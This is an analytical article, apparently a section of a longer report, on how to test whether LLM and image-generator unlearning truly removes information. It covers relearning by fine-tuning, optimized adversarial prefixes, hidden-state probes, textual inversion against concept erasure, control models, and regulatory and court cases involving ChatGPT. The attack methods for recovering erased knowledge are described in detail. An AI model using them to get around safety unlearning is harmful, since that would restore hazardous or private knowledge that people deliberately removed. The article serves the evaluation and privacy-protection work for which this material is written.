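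Retraining on ten examples restored the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove, even though the logit lens reached only 31.8 percent, a result that alone would have suggested the knowledge was gone. A method for examining hidden states may miss knowledge that is still there, just as an output test may miss it by using the wrong questions.

### Methods meant to withstand retraining

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also proposes an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model to defeat its own probes. Probes on several layers learn to recover the forget set, and the model then changes so that even the best probes do badly. The full objective is

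$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal L_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal L_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\right].$$

The term $\mathcal L_f$ suppresses the forgotten outputs, $\mathcal L_r$ protects performance on the retain set, and $\mathcal L_p$ is the total error of the best probes $\phi^*$ on the chosen layers $L_p$. Because $\mathcal L_p$ is subtracted, the loss falls as the probes' error rises. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

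The researchers then trained PARS and its competitors for 75 steps on a small part of MUSE's forgotten news articles. The competitors included SAM, a method designed to resist relearning.

| Method | Word-for-word memory: before | After 75 steps | Knowledge: before | After 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
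| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning best, but much of the text still came back. According to the paper's summary, PARS lowered word-for-word memory after relearning by 61 percent and knowledge by 19 percent compared with SAM, but the scores in the paper's table give reductions of 35 and 10 percent. On TOFU, PARS started with less leakage than NPO, but after relearning both leaked on 20.4 percent of questions.

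This test is less rigorous than Deeb and Roger's. The 75 steps raised SimNPO's word-for-word score to 78.9, above the original model's 56.3 before any unlearning, so they must have taught the model some of the text. MUSE's retrained model scores 20.8 with no extra training, so a score of 26.8 might be close to what it would reach after the same steps.

Yoon and colleagues try a simpler defense, having GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set before unlearning so that the method cannot succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, training on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten ones. However, the model's ROUGE score on authors it should have remembered was only 0.41, up from 0.10 without rewording but far below the roughly 0.98 that Llama 2 7B scores when it has learned the TOFU answers. This damage may partly explain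 why the model resisted relearning.

Lee and colleagues got their best results by applying an ordinary unlearning method, then training a student from random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This does not require a retrained model as the teacher. In some of the tests, the student relearned almost as slowly as a retrained model. If the teacher's outputs contain no information about a fact, a student trained only on those outputs cannot learn it. Passing an output test is therefore better evidence of unlearning for the student than for its teacher, provided that the company can show how it trained the student.

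Starting from random weights costs almost as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, called UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$ before distillation:

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. In the small experiments, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining took.

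The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained by Google. With $\alpha=0.25$, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered accuracy on a general exam from 55 to 49 percent. With $\alpha=0.6$, accuracy fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and usefulness. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair training, which used 0.015 percent as many tokens as Google used to train the model. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model of commercial size.

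The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, concludes that none of the three families of methods it reviews makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

### Who could bring the fact back

If Marsh worries only about people limited to a chat window, output tests are closer to what she needs. Deeb and Roger agree that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard to reach may be enough. They still prefer to test for removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts.

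If a model's weights are published, any competent user could retrain it as relearning tests do. Hu and colleagues note that some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Such a company could reject training data about Marsh, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless-looking data in the same format as the forgotten facts would be much harder to catch.

These results could also matter to chat users, because the company itself keeps working on its model. It might test the model at full precision and then serve a four-bit copy, or fine-tune it next month on an unrelated task. Either step could unintentionally bring "Tartu" back. The company would then have tested a different version from the one Marsh's acquaintances are using, so it should repeat the test on every version it releases.

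## Control experiments on models that never had the information

Suppose an engineer trains Marsh's unlearned model a little more, or puts a strange string of words in front of the question, and the model answers "Tartu". The weights may have encoded the birthplace all along, the extra training or the string may have supplied it, or the model may have guessed. To find out, the engineer can run the same test on a control model known never to have had the information. If the control model answers "Tartu" just as often, the answer is no evidence that the unlearned model retained anything.

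Across many facts, the control model's score gives the test's false alarm rate $f$, which shows how far to discount a result. If the test's catch rate is $s$ and the unlearned model retains a share $\rho$ of the facts, the share $a$ that it answers correctly is

$$a=\rho s+(1-\rho)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 60 percent and $s$ is 90 percent. The unlearned model then retains about 63 percent of the facts if the control model gets 10 percent right, but only 25 percent if the control model gets 50 percent right.

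### Training that teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues checked whether a relearning test on TOFU can produce answers that a model never learned. They turned the benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of its 200 invented authors. They then trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on held-out questions. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of the invented authors to recover.

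They attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the benchmark. GPT-4 generated all the fictional authors, so learning about some of them may help a model guess about others. The training may also have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions in general. And if the two sets shared any authors, the model could have inferred some answers from others, as a probe trained on TOFU could. Whichever explanation is right, the improvement would look like returning knowledge in a relearning test. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using random birthdays, and their control model stayed near chance on them.

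A relearning test can also miss information that a model still has. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions, using NPO, and another that had unlearned it from running text, using RMU. They trained each on permitted biology in both forms. The models tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the form matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the company unlearned Marsh's biography may pick the wrong form, see little recovery and conclude too early that the birthplace is gone.

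### A prompt long enough to hold the answers

Prompts can also add information, which is harder to notice. Łucki and colleagues attacked unlearned models with a program that searches for a prefix of 100 tokens, usually meaningless ones, to put before every question. The search used fewer than ten questions, and the resulting prefix raised accuracy on the whole WMDP biology test, about 1,300 questions, to nearly 55 percent.

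Feng and colleagues ask whether the prefix itself could have contained the answers. Picking one of four options takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits, so the correct answers amount to about

$$1300\times2\times0.55=1430\ \text{bits}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a prefix of 100 tokens can carry up to

$$100\times\log_2 32000\approx1500\ \text{bits}.$$

The answers would just fit. In fact they would fit easily, because the first figure counts the answers that a model gets right by guessing. Information theory gives a lower minimum for a code that may make mistakes. To get 55 percent of random four-way answers right, it needs

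$$1300\times\big(2-H(0.45)-0.45\log_2 3\big)\approx380\ \text{bits},$$

where $H(0.45)\approx0.99$ is the entropy of an event with a probability of 0.45.

The prefix has room for the answers, but that does not mean it contains them. The search that produced it used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Everything else in the prefix came from the two models used in the search. Anything that came from the unlearned model was already in that model's weights. The original model, which still has the answers, also influenced the prefix, because the search favored prefixes that moved the unlearned model's internal states closer to the original's. But it is hard to see how a comparison on a handful of questions could pass on the answers to more than a thousand others. The bit count therefore raises a fair doubt about the attack but gives little reason to think that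 the prefix supplied the answers.

Feng and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the answers could reach the model through the prompt. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers. Using seven questions, they searched for a prefix that worked on this copy, then added it to the start of the questions they gave the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, or roughly 175 more correct answers. They conclude that optimizing a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set.

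A simpler explanation is that the prefix improved the model's guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of this test right, so a prefix that nudged the model toward long options could add several points without conveying any answers. Repeating the experiment with a copy overfitted to wrong answers would distinguish the two explanations. If the prefix transmits answers, the ordinary model should start choosing those wrong answers. The prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning, so under either explanation, a similar gain in an unlearned model would not by itself show that the prefix had undone the unlearning.

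An engineer could run a similar check on Marsh's birthplace without a second model. They would search for a prefix that makes the model answer "Tartu", then search equally hard for one that makes it answer "Narva", a town where she was not born. If "Narva" is as easy to obtain, the search can put any town into the model's answer, so obtaining "Tartu" this way is no evidence of retention.

### Letters and sentences

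The same attack can look successful or useless depending on how the tester reads the answer. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the unlearned model with the prefix gave the highest probability to the right letter, A to D, on 53.9 percent of the questions. When they judged the model's written answers instead, 26.3 percent were right. If the prefix had fully restored the knowledge, the written answers should have improved more. But writing an answer is harder than choosing one, so the low figure doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing.

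Further training gave a similar result. The unlearned models recovered their original accuracy when the researchers measured it by answer letters, but recovered less when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially in models unlearned with NPO.

They also searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model answer correctly, and counted a success if it was short enough. They used the first 100 questions in each of WMDP's three subjects. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, NPO and RMU each made success slightly rarer than in the original model. When the letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both made success much rarer. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made success rarer on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to make it more common. A company could therefore choose the answer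 format that favors its own method.

For long texts, the length of the prompt can help show whether the prompt supplied the information. The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. If a ten-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, much of the passage must come from the model. This works well for a song lyric but not for a short answer like "Tartu", because no prompt is much shorter than the answer.

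### Two principles for fairer tests

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* means that a test should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including open-ended questions. They also recommend setting and publishing a limit on the information that an attack may inject, reporting leaks separately for each answer format, and treating a text that the model still has memorized as proof that unlearning failed. Failing to find memorization would remain inconclusive.

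The first principle is difficult to apply to relearning tests, which work by adding training. A control model gets around this because the tester can give it the same training and subtract its result. A budget in bits is also a crude limit. A 100-token prefix has the same capacity whether the search for it used seven questions or the whole answer key, but only the answer key could have supplied a thousand answers. It would be more useful to publish exactly which data and models the attack had access to.

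### When the control model is lucky

In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the retrained model seems to have answered a MUSE question correctly by luck. The question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, the model returned a string of codes, but the most revealing of 64 sampled answers gave 669.

A model that never saw the article could guess 669 from the question, since a replacement for 666 is quite likely to be a similar number and the model gets 64 attempts. Models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and BLUR-NPO also named 669 in their most revealing answers, and the paper counts these as failures of unlearning. But the retrained model did the same, so these answers are little evidence that the three models retained the article. The original model's answer is stronger evidence, because it names the bus operator,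 MZK Gdynia, which the question does not mention.

On other questions, the control did not guess the right answer. One TOFU question asks about the main subject of Ji-Yeon Park's books, which is leadership. In the most revealing of 128 answers from each model, the retrained model said psychology, while the BLUR-NPO model gave the right subject. This makes it more likely that BLUR-NPO failed to remove some of the information. But one correct answer in 128 against none could still be luck, so a tester should count the correct answers from both models instead of looking only at the most revealing one.

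### A model that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues made control models on a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which came to about 8 percent of the main training data. The weak filter was the same except in the last phase of training, when documents that a classifier classified as harmless were put back. In a check against labeled documents, the list caught about 98 percent of the relevant ones, so the models may have been trained on a few.

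WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than they look. Three other language models, given the four options without the question, picked the right answer 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 of the questions. The table shows accuracy in percent on these 405, the remaining 868, and the whole test.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable from the options | Remaining questions |
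|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Suppose a company applied an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and its score fell to 40 percent. The model would seem to have kept 54 percent of its advantage over random guessing, which is expected to score 25 percent, but it would have kept almost none of its advantage over the strongly filtered model. Several studies of WMDP treat 25 percent as the score of a model that lacks the information, but these results suggest that such a model would score higher on the full test.

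The filtered models may have scored above 25 percent because they had learned other biology, or because the remaining questions still contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a test that did not show the models the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. To check whether the models were simply unused to multiple choice, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two percentage points on the harder questions.

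### Trying to teach the knowledge back

The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, over about 10,000 steps. They gave the same training to models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards of this kind.

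Training on ordinary Wikipedia text provided the more useful comparison for relearning tests. It quickly undid circuit breaking, much as training on a few harmless texts had undone RMU in the tests by Łucki and colleagues, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the removed subject. Knowledge that comes back after unrelated training was therefore probably still in the weights. Knowledge that appears after long training on the subject itself is weaker evidence that the model had retained it, since even a filtered model can eventually learn the subject that way.

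Several other interventions made the filtered models look as if they knew more than they did:

- One attack adjusted the models' internal states, using 32 sample questions. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models could not see the options. The researchers suspect that it had found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.
- Training on deliberately falsified versions of the scientific papers often raised the filtered models' scores. False text should not teach correct facts. It may have made the models better at spotting which option sounded like biology, although some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.
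- When the prompt included an abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A tester who included such a passage would learn only that the model can read.

Without the filtered models, a tester could have mistaken any of these results for knowledge that had survived unlearning.

Such controls are expensive. Training each model took about 15,600 hours on one high-end chip, and the contract for all of the project's main training runs was $476,000. The models are also small and were not meant to compete with the best of their size. A company that used a small model as a stand-in for a large one would probably underestimate how often false alarms occur, because more capable models usually guess better.

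### Erased pictures

It is hardest to tell where an answer came from when the model is an image generator. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. The prompt guides this process through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its words. Concept erasure is unlearning that aims to make such a model unable to draw a certain object, style or person.

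Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They left the weights of each erased model unchanged and searched for the embedding of an invented word that would bring the concept back. This technique, textual inversion, uses a few pictures of the concept. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to a picture and looks for the embedding $v$ that best helps the model predict that noise:

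$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v,t)\big\|^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's compressed version of the noisy picture at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise.

The experiments used 30 pictures for each object and 25 for each person. For ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, a classifier recognized the concept in 77.9 percent of the original model's pictures. After erasure, the figure averaged 9.9 percent with the object's name in the prompt and 57.9 percent with the learned embedding. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the embedding raised recognition from 8 to 67 percent. People rating how well pictures matched an artist's style gave the erased models' pictures 1.3 out of 5 with ordinary prompts and 3.7 with the embedding.

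Pham and colleagues conclude that the concepts were still in the models. But *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a later benchmark for erasure, describes textual inversion as a way for users to inject concepts from a few reference images. People use it, for example, to make a generator draw their own dog. An embedding in this version of Stable Diffusion has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 12,000 bits, eight times the capacity of the 100-token prefix. The search also uses pictures of the target directly, so information from them can enter the embedding. A model that was never trained on pictures of churches might still draw one if an embedding combined features it had learned, such as a tower, stone walls and arched windows.

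### Teaching a picture to a model that never saw it

Pham and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two controls. First, they tried textual inversion with four film characters on ordinary Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the collection of web images they searched as a stand-in for its training data. Gwen Stacy appears only a few times, and Spider-Man 2099 doesn't appear at all because the character's film came out after the collection. The technique worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Second, they trained two small generators on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. Textual inversion was worse at producing zeros from that model.

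Both controls support the paper's conclusion, but the paper doesn't quantify "worse". It shows the results as sample pictures and gives no recognition rates, so nobody can subtract a false alarm rate from the 57.9 percent. A comic-book costume may also be harder to assemble from familiar parts than a golf ball. If so, testing with characters understates how often false alarms would occur for the erased objects.

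Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct control in *Opt-In Art*. They trained a generator from scratch on about nine million photographs, from which they had filtered out pictures that contained art. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures and logos, but none contained a painting. They then tried textual inversion with paintings by Van Gogh on both Stable Diffusion and their own model, and only Stable Diffusion produced his style from the learned embedding.

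This suggests that an embedding cannot teach a style to a model that has never seen a painting. But a model that had missed only Van Gogh's paintings would know other painters' brushwork and colors, and an embedding might combine these into his style. The photograph model may also have failed partly because it was weaker in general than Stable Diffusion, with a different text encoder and far less training data.

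Changing the weights gave a very different result. After Ren and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, the model could imitate their styles. In a comparison of style, 76 percent of participants preferred the model's pictures to those that Stable Diffusion made when prompted with the artist's name. If a short round of training on an artist's paintings brings a style back to an erased model, that is poor evidence that the model retained the style, because the same training can teach it to a model that had never been trained on a painting.

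### Probes that bring part of the picture

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. A method may steer the model away from a concept it can still draw, or it may make the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever guidance it gets. They applied several probes to seven methods, using ten objects and three artistic styles. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. UCE edits the weights that connect words to the picture, and STEREO looks for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized concepts the model was supposed to keep.

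| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The second column partly addresses the worry about injected concepts. The same search succeeded on 71.2 percent of pictures after UCE and 0.6 percent after gradient ascent, so the pictures used in the search are not enough to make every model draw the concept. But gradient ascent also left the model much worse at drawing other things. A damaged model may fail to follow any embedding, so it is a poor substitute for an undamaged model that never learned the concept.

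Other probes give the erased model part of the answer. For the third column, the original model carried out the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture, so the erased model may only have been completing a church that the original had begun. When the original carried out ten steps, recognition for STEREO rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent. In another probe, the erased model filled in a hidden square in the middle of a picture. The square covered only about a fifth of the picture, so the classifier could often recognize the object from the rest. Even after gradient ascent, it recognized the object 61.7 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the contents of the square alone matched the concept.

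The extra-noise probe adds randomness at each step, without giving the model any pictures of the concept, so the output can differ more from the model's usual result. In some published examples, this brought back a church that a learned embedding had failed to recover, so a failed embedding doesn't prove that a concept is gone. However, the researchers made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one closest to the concept, which makes a chance match more likely, as repeating a question does with a language model. For UCE, a standard sampler with ordinary randomness reached 18.3 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the probe.

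Lu and colleagues compare the erased models only with the unedited one. Their results can show which methods leave a concept easier to recover, but not how often each probe would produce the concept from a model that never learned it. To measure that, researchers could leave one kind of object, such as churches, out of a generator's training data and run the same probes on it. Ren and colleagues trained their photograph model in about 11,400 chip-hours, less than a tenth of what the original Stable Diffusion took, so a university group could afford the experiment.

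## What deployed systems, regulators and courts show

Suppose the model that names Tartu is the one behind ChatGPT. Marsh can submit a web form, question the model in a chat window and, if those fail, go to a regulator or a court. She can't retrain the model, probe its layers or build a control model.

### Asking OpenAI for erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as training data, but that this reading is still open to debate.

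OpenAI takes removal requests through a form called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company says that a successful request prevents the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. It does not commit there to changing the model's weights, and it describes no test that would show applicants whether their request had worked.

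Marsh would have to send links to chats that contain her details, proof of identity, and reasons the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI would then weigh her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and a correct and harmless birthplace might not qualify. The form also doesn't suit someone whose details the weights encode but who has never seen them in an answer, because that person has no chat to link to.

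OpenAI adds that ChatGPT may search the web before it answers, so even a leak is weaker evidence that the model still retains the information. If ChatGPT answers "Tartu" after OpenAI has granted Marsh's request, it may have just found the word on a newspaper page. She would have to repeat the question with search turned off to rule that out.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint, made through the Dutch regulator, by a person who wanted, among other things, a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about someone. It searched for this person's email address and found no instance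 of it. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The search reveals little about the rest of the person's data. Marsh's biography gives her name and birthplace but probably no email address, so a search or filter that relied on the address would miss it. If a filter did catch every page about her, OpenAI would train its next model without those pages, which would be better evidence of removal than any output test. But the promise does not change the current model, and Marsh would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the next model's training data. In the Irish case, the regulator asked whether the complainant was satisfied, received no reply, and treated the matter as settled. Its record contains no mention of an examination of the model.

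### The names that ChatGPT could not output

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to output the name "David Mayer". The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that the names Jonathan Turley, David Faber, Jonathan Zittrain and Brian Hood had the same effect. Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery. Turley, a law professor, had complained of false references to sexual harassment accusations. Zittrain, also a law professor, had made no request and did not know why his name was blocked.

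OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and soon made the name available again. It did not comment specifically on the other names, but said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

The block affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not the programming interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models (Willison, 2024). If both ran the same model, that model could still produce the names, and something outside it was blocking them in the apps. OpenAI's reference to a "tool" fits this explanation.

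Without that second route, users would have had much less to go on. Let $M(q)$ be the model's answer to a question $q$, and let $g$ be a filter that checks the answer and replaces it if necessary. The user sees only $g(M(q))$. The company could instead alter the weights to make a new model $M'$ for which

$$M'(q)=g(M(q))\quad\text{for every } q.$$

The two systems would then give identical answers, so users could not tell them apart by questioning them. The block on "David Mayer" was conspicuous because the reply broke off with an error. A filter that replaced the answer with "I don't know who that is" would have looked just like refusal training, and perhaps like real ignorance.

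Asking the system about itself does not help. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to output the name, it replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name not related to something harmful or private. The other four names still caused errors at the time. A filter can block a model's answers without changing the model, so the model has no special information about the filter.

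A sixth name, Guido Scorza, may show how OpenAI once handled an erasure request. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using the right to be forgotten to delete ChatGPT's data about him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocklisting his name. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the other names show that people could be listed for different reasons.

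Blocking a name is also a crude way to protect a person, because it affects everyone who shares the name and does not block questions that describe the person without naming them.

### The two noyb complaints

The main issue in two complaints by noyb, an Austrian organization that brings privacy cases, is whether a block of this kind satisfies the law. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block it on certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking would leave the false date in the system, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

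The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. No one has ever accused him of any crime. But noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that the story gave his real home town, Trondheim, the right number of sons, and roughly the right age gap between them.

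These details suggest that the weights encoded something about him, but they don't prove it. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model that invents a Norwegian family will sometimes place it there. A control would be to ask the same question about many invented Norwegian names. If one in twenty of the invented people also came from Trondheim and had three sons, the match would be fairly good evidence that the model had learned about Holmen. A much lower rate would make the evidence very strong. The complaint reports no such comparison.

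By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. OpenAI had released a new model, and ChatGPT now searched the web when asked about a person. The story's absence is weak evidence that the original model had unlearned it, because answers based on search results show little about what the model would produce without searching.

noyb says that Holmen cannot be sure the output is gone for good unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. For an invented story, even that may not be enough. The formal definition of unlearning starts from a forget set, and there may be no page that calls Holmen a murderer. A model retrained without any mention of him might still invent a crime for an unfamiliar Norwegian name. In his case, removing training data and preventing a false output are separate problems.

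noyb's own request to the regulator is less strict than its criticism of blocking. It asks for an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it goes further than a filter. But the unlearning method RMU changes the weights too, and in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, training on ten harmless texts brought back most of the knowledge it had suppressed. OpenAI could therefore comply with the order and still leave the association in the weights.

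Neither complaint has led to a published decision on these questions. Austria's regulator passed the first to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, it reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after filing. Norway's regulator also handed the lead on the second case to Ireland. noyb listed that complaint as pending 20 months after filing, in about November 2026, and the latest event in noyb's log is from June 2025.

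Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, the best-known European penalty against the company, but an Italian court annulled the fine. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*, the court did so because Ireland had become the responsible authority before the Italian decision was final. That reason is unrelated to what the model contained, so the case did not settle the matter either. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that no other European regulator has since published a final decision on ChatGPT's first months.

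### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national privacy regulators coordinate their work, has come closest to setting an official standard of proof. Ireland's regulator asked the board whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. If it isn't, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that this depends on the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a mathematical form that differs from the original text but from which someone can still obtain the information. A model designed to provide personal data from its training is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

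- that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That likelihood depends on the cost and time involved, what other information the person has, and the state of technology.

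In the terms used for Marsh's case, this is a test of resistance. A model can pass even if it differs from one retrained without her data, or if its weights keep a trace of her birthplace that nobody could reasonably recover. The same model could later stop being anonymous without changing, if someone published a practical new way to extract data from it.

The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Suppose a regulator required that a person's data appear in fewer than one in a million answers to a given question. To show this with 95 percent confidence by sampling alone, the company would need about three million answers to that question without a leak. The standard also applies to each person separately, so a low average leak rate across a benchmark would not meet it. In practice, no company could establish anonymity by questioning its model, and the EDPB does not suggest this method.

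The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive by itself. A regulator should look at how the company chose and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy in training, and whether anyone audited the work. Measures that act on outputs also count, but the EDPB notes that they may only make it harder to obtain data through queries, without protecting against someone who has direct access to the model. A regulator may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

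The EDPB agrees with much of the research that passing a test against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". These attacks include membership inference, the reproduction of training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker infers training data from a model's responses. The EDPB says a regulator should ask how many tests the company ran, how often it ran them, and how good they were.

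The documents should state who ran each test, when, how, and with what results. They should also describe the measures taken for each source of training data, list the sources' web addresses, and give the ratio of training data to weights, which affects how much a model can memorize. If the regulator still can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because only the company has the weights and the training records.

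A company that trained a model on personal data unlawfully has a strong reason to claim that the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that if the company then makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of using it afterwards. A regulator that accepted a weak output test as proof of anonymity would let the company keep benefiting from data it had no right to use.

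The opinion is less useful for a single erasure request. It concerns whether a whole model is free of personal data, and a model that can discuss any living politician is unlikely to pass. Marsh's question is narrower, and the EDPB does not say what evidence would show that a non-anonymous model has lost one person's data. The opinion's distinction between queries and direct access would still help her, because she could ask OpenAI which of the two its answer covers.

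### Song lyrics as proof of memorization

Courts have gone further than regulators in deciding what outputs prove. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. The Munich regional court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. A court can establish that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the model's response to a simple prompt, according to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

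According to PwC's *LG München*, the lyrics were too long and complex for the output to match them by coincidence. A street address is stronger evidence than the name of a town for the same reason. The simple prompts also could not have supplied the words, as Feng and colleagues worried that long, optimized prompts might.

An output can't show which web page the model learned the lyrics from, but this doesn't matter for GEMA, because a copy of the song counts whatever its source.

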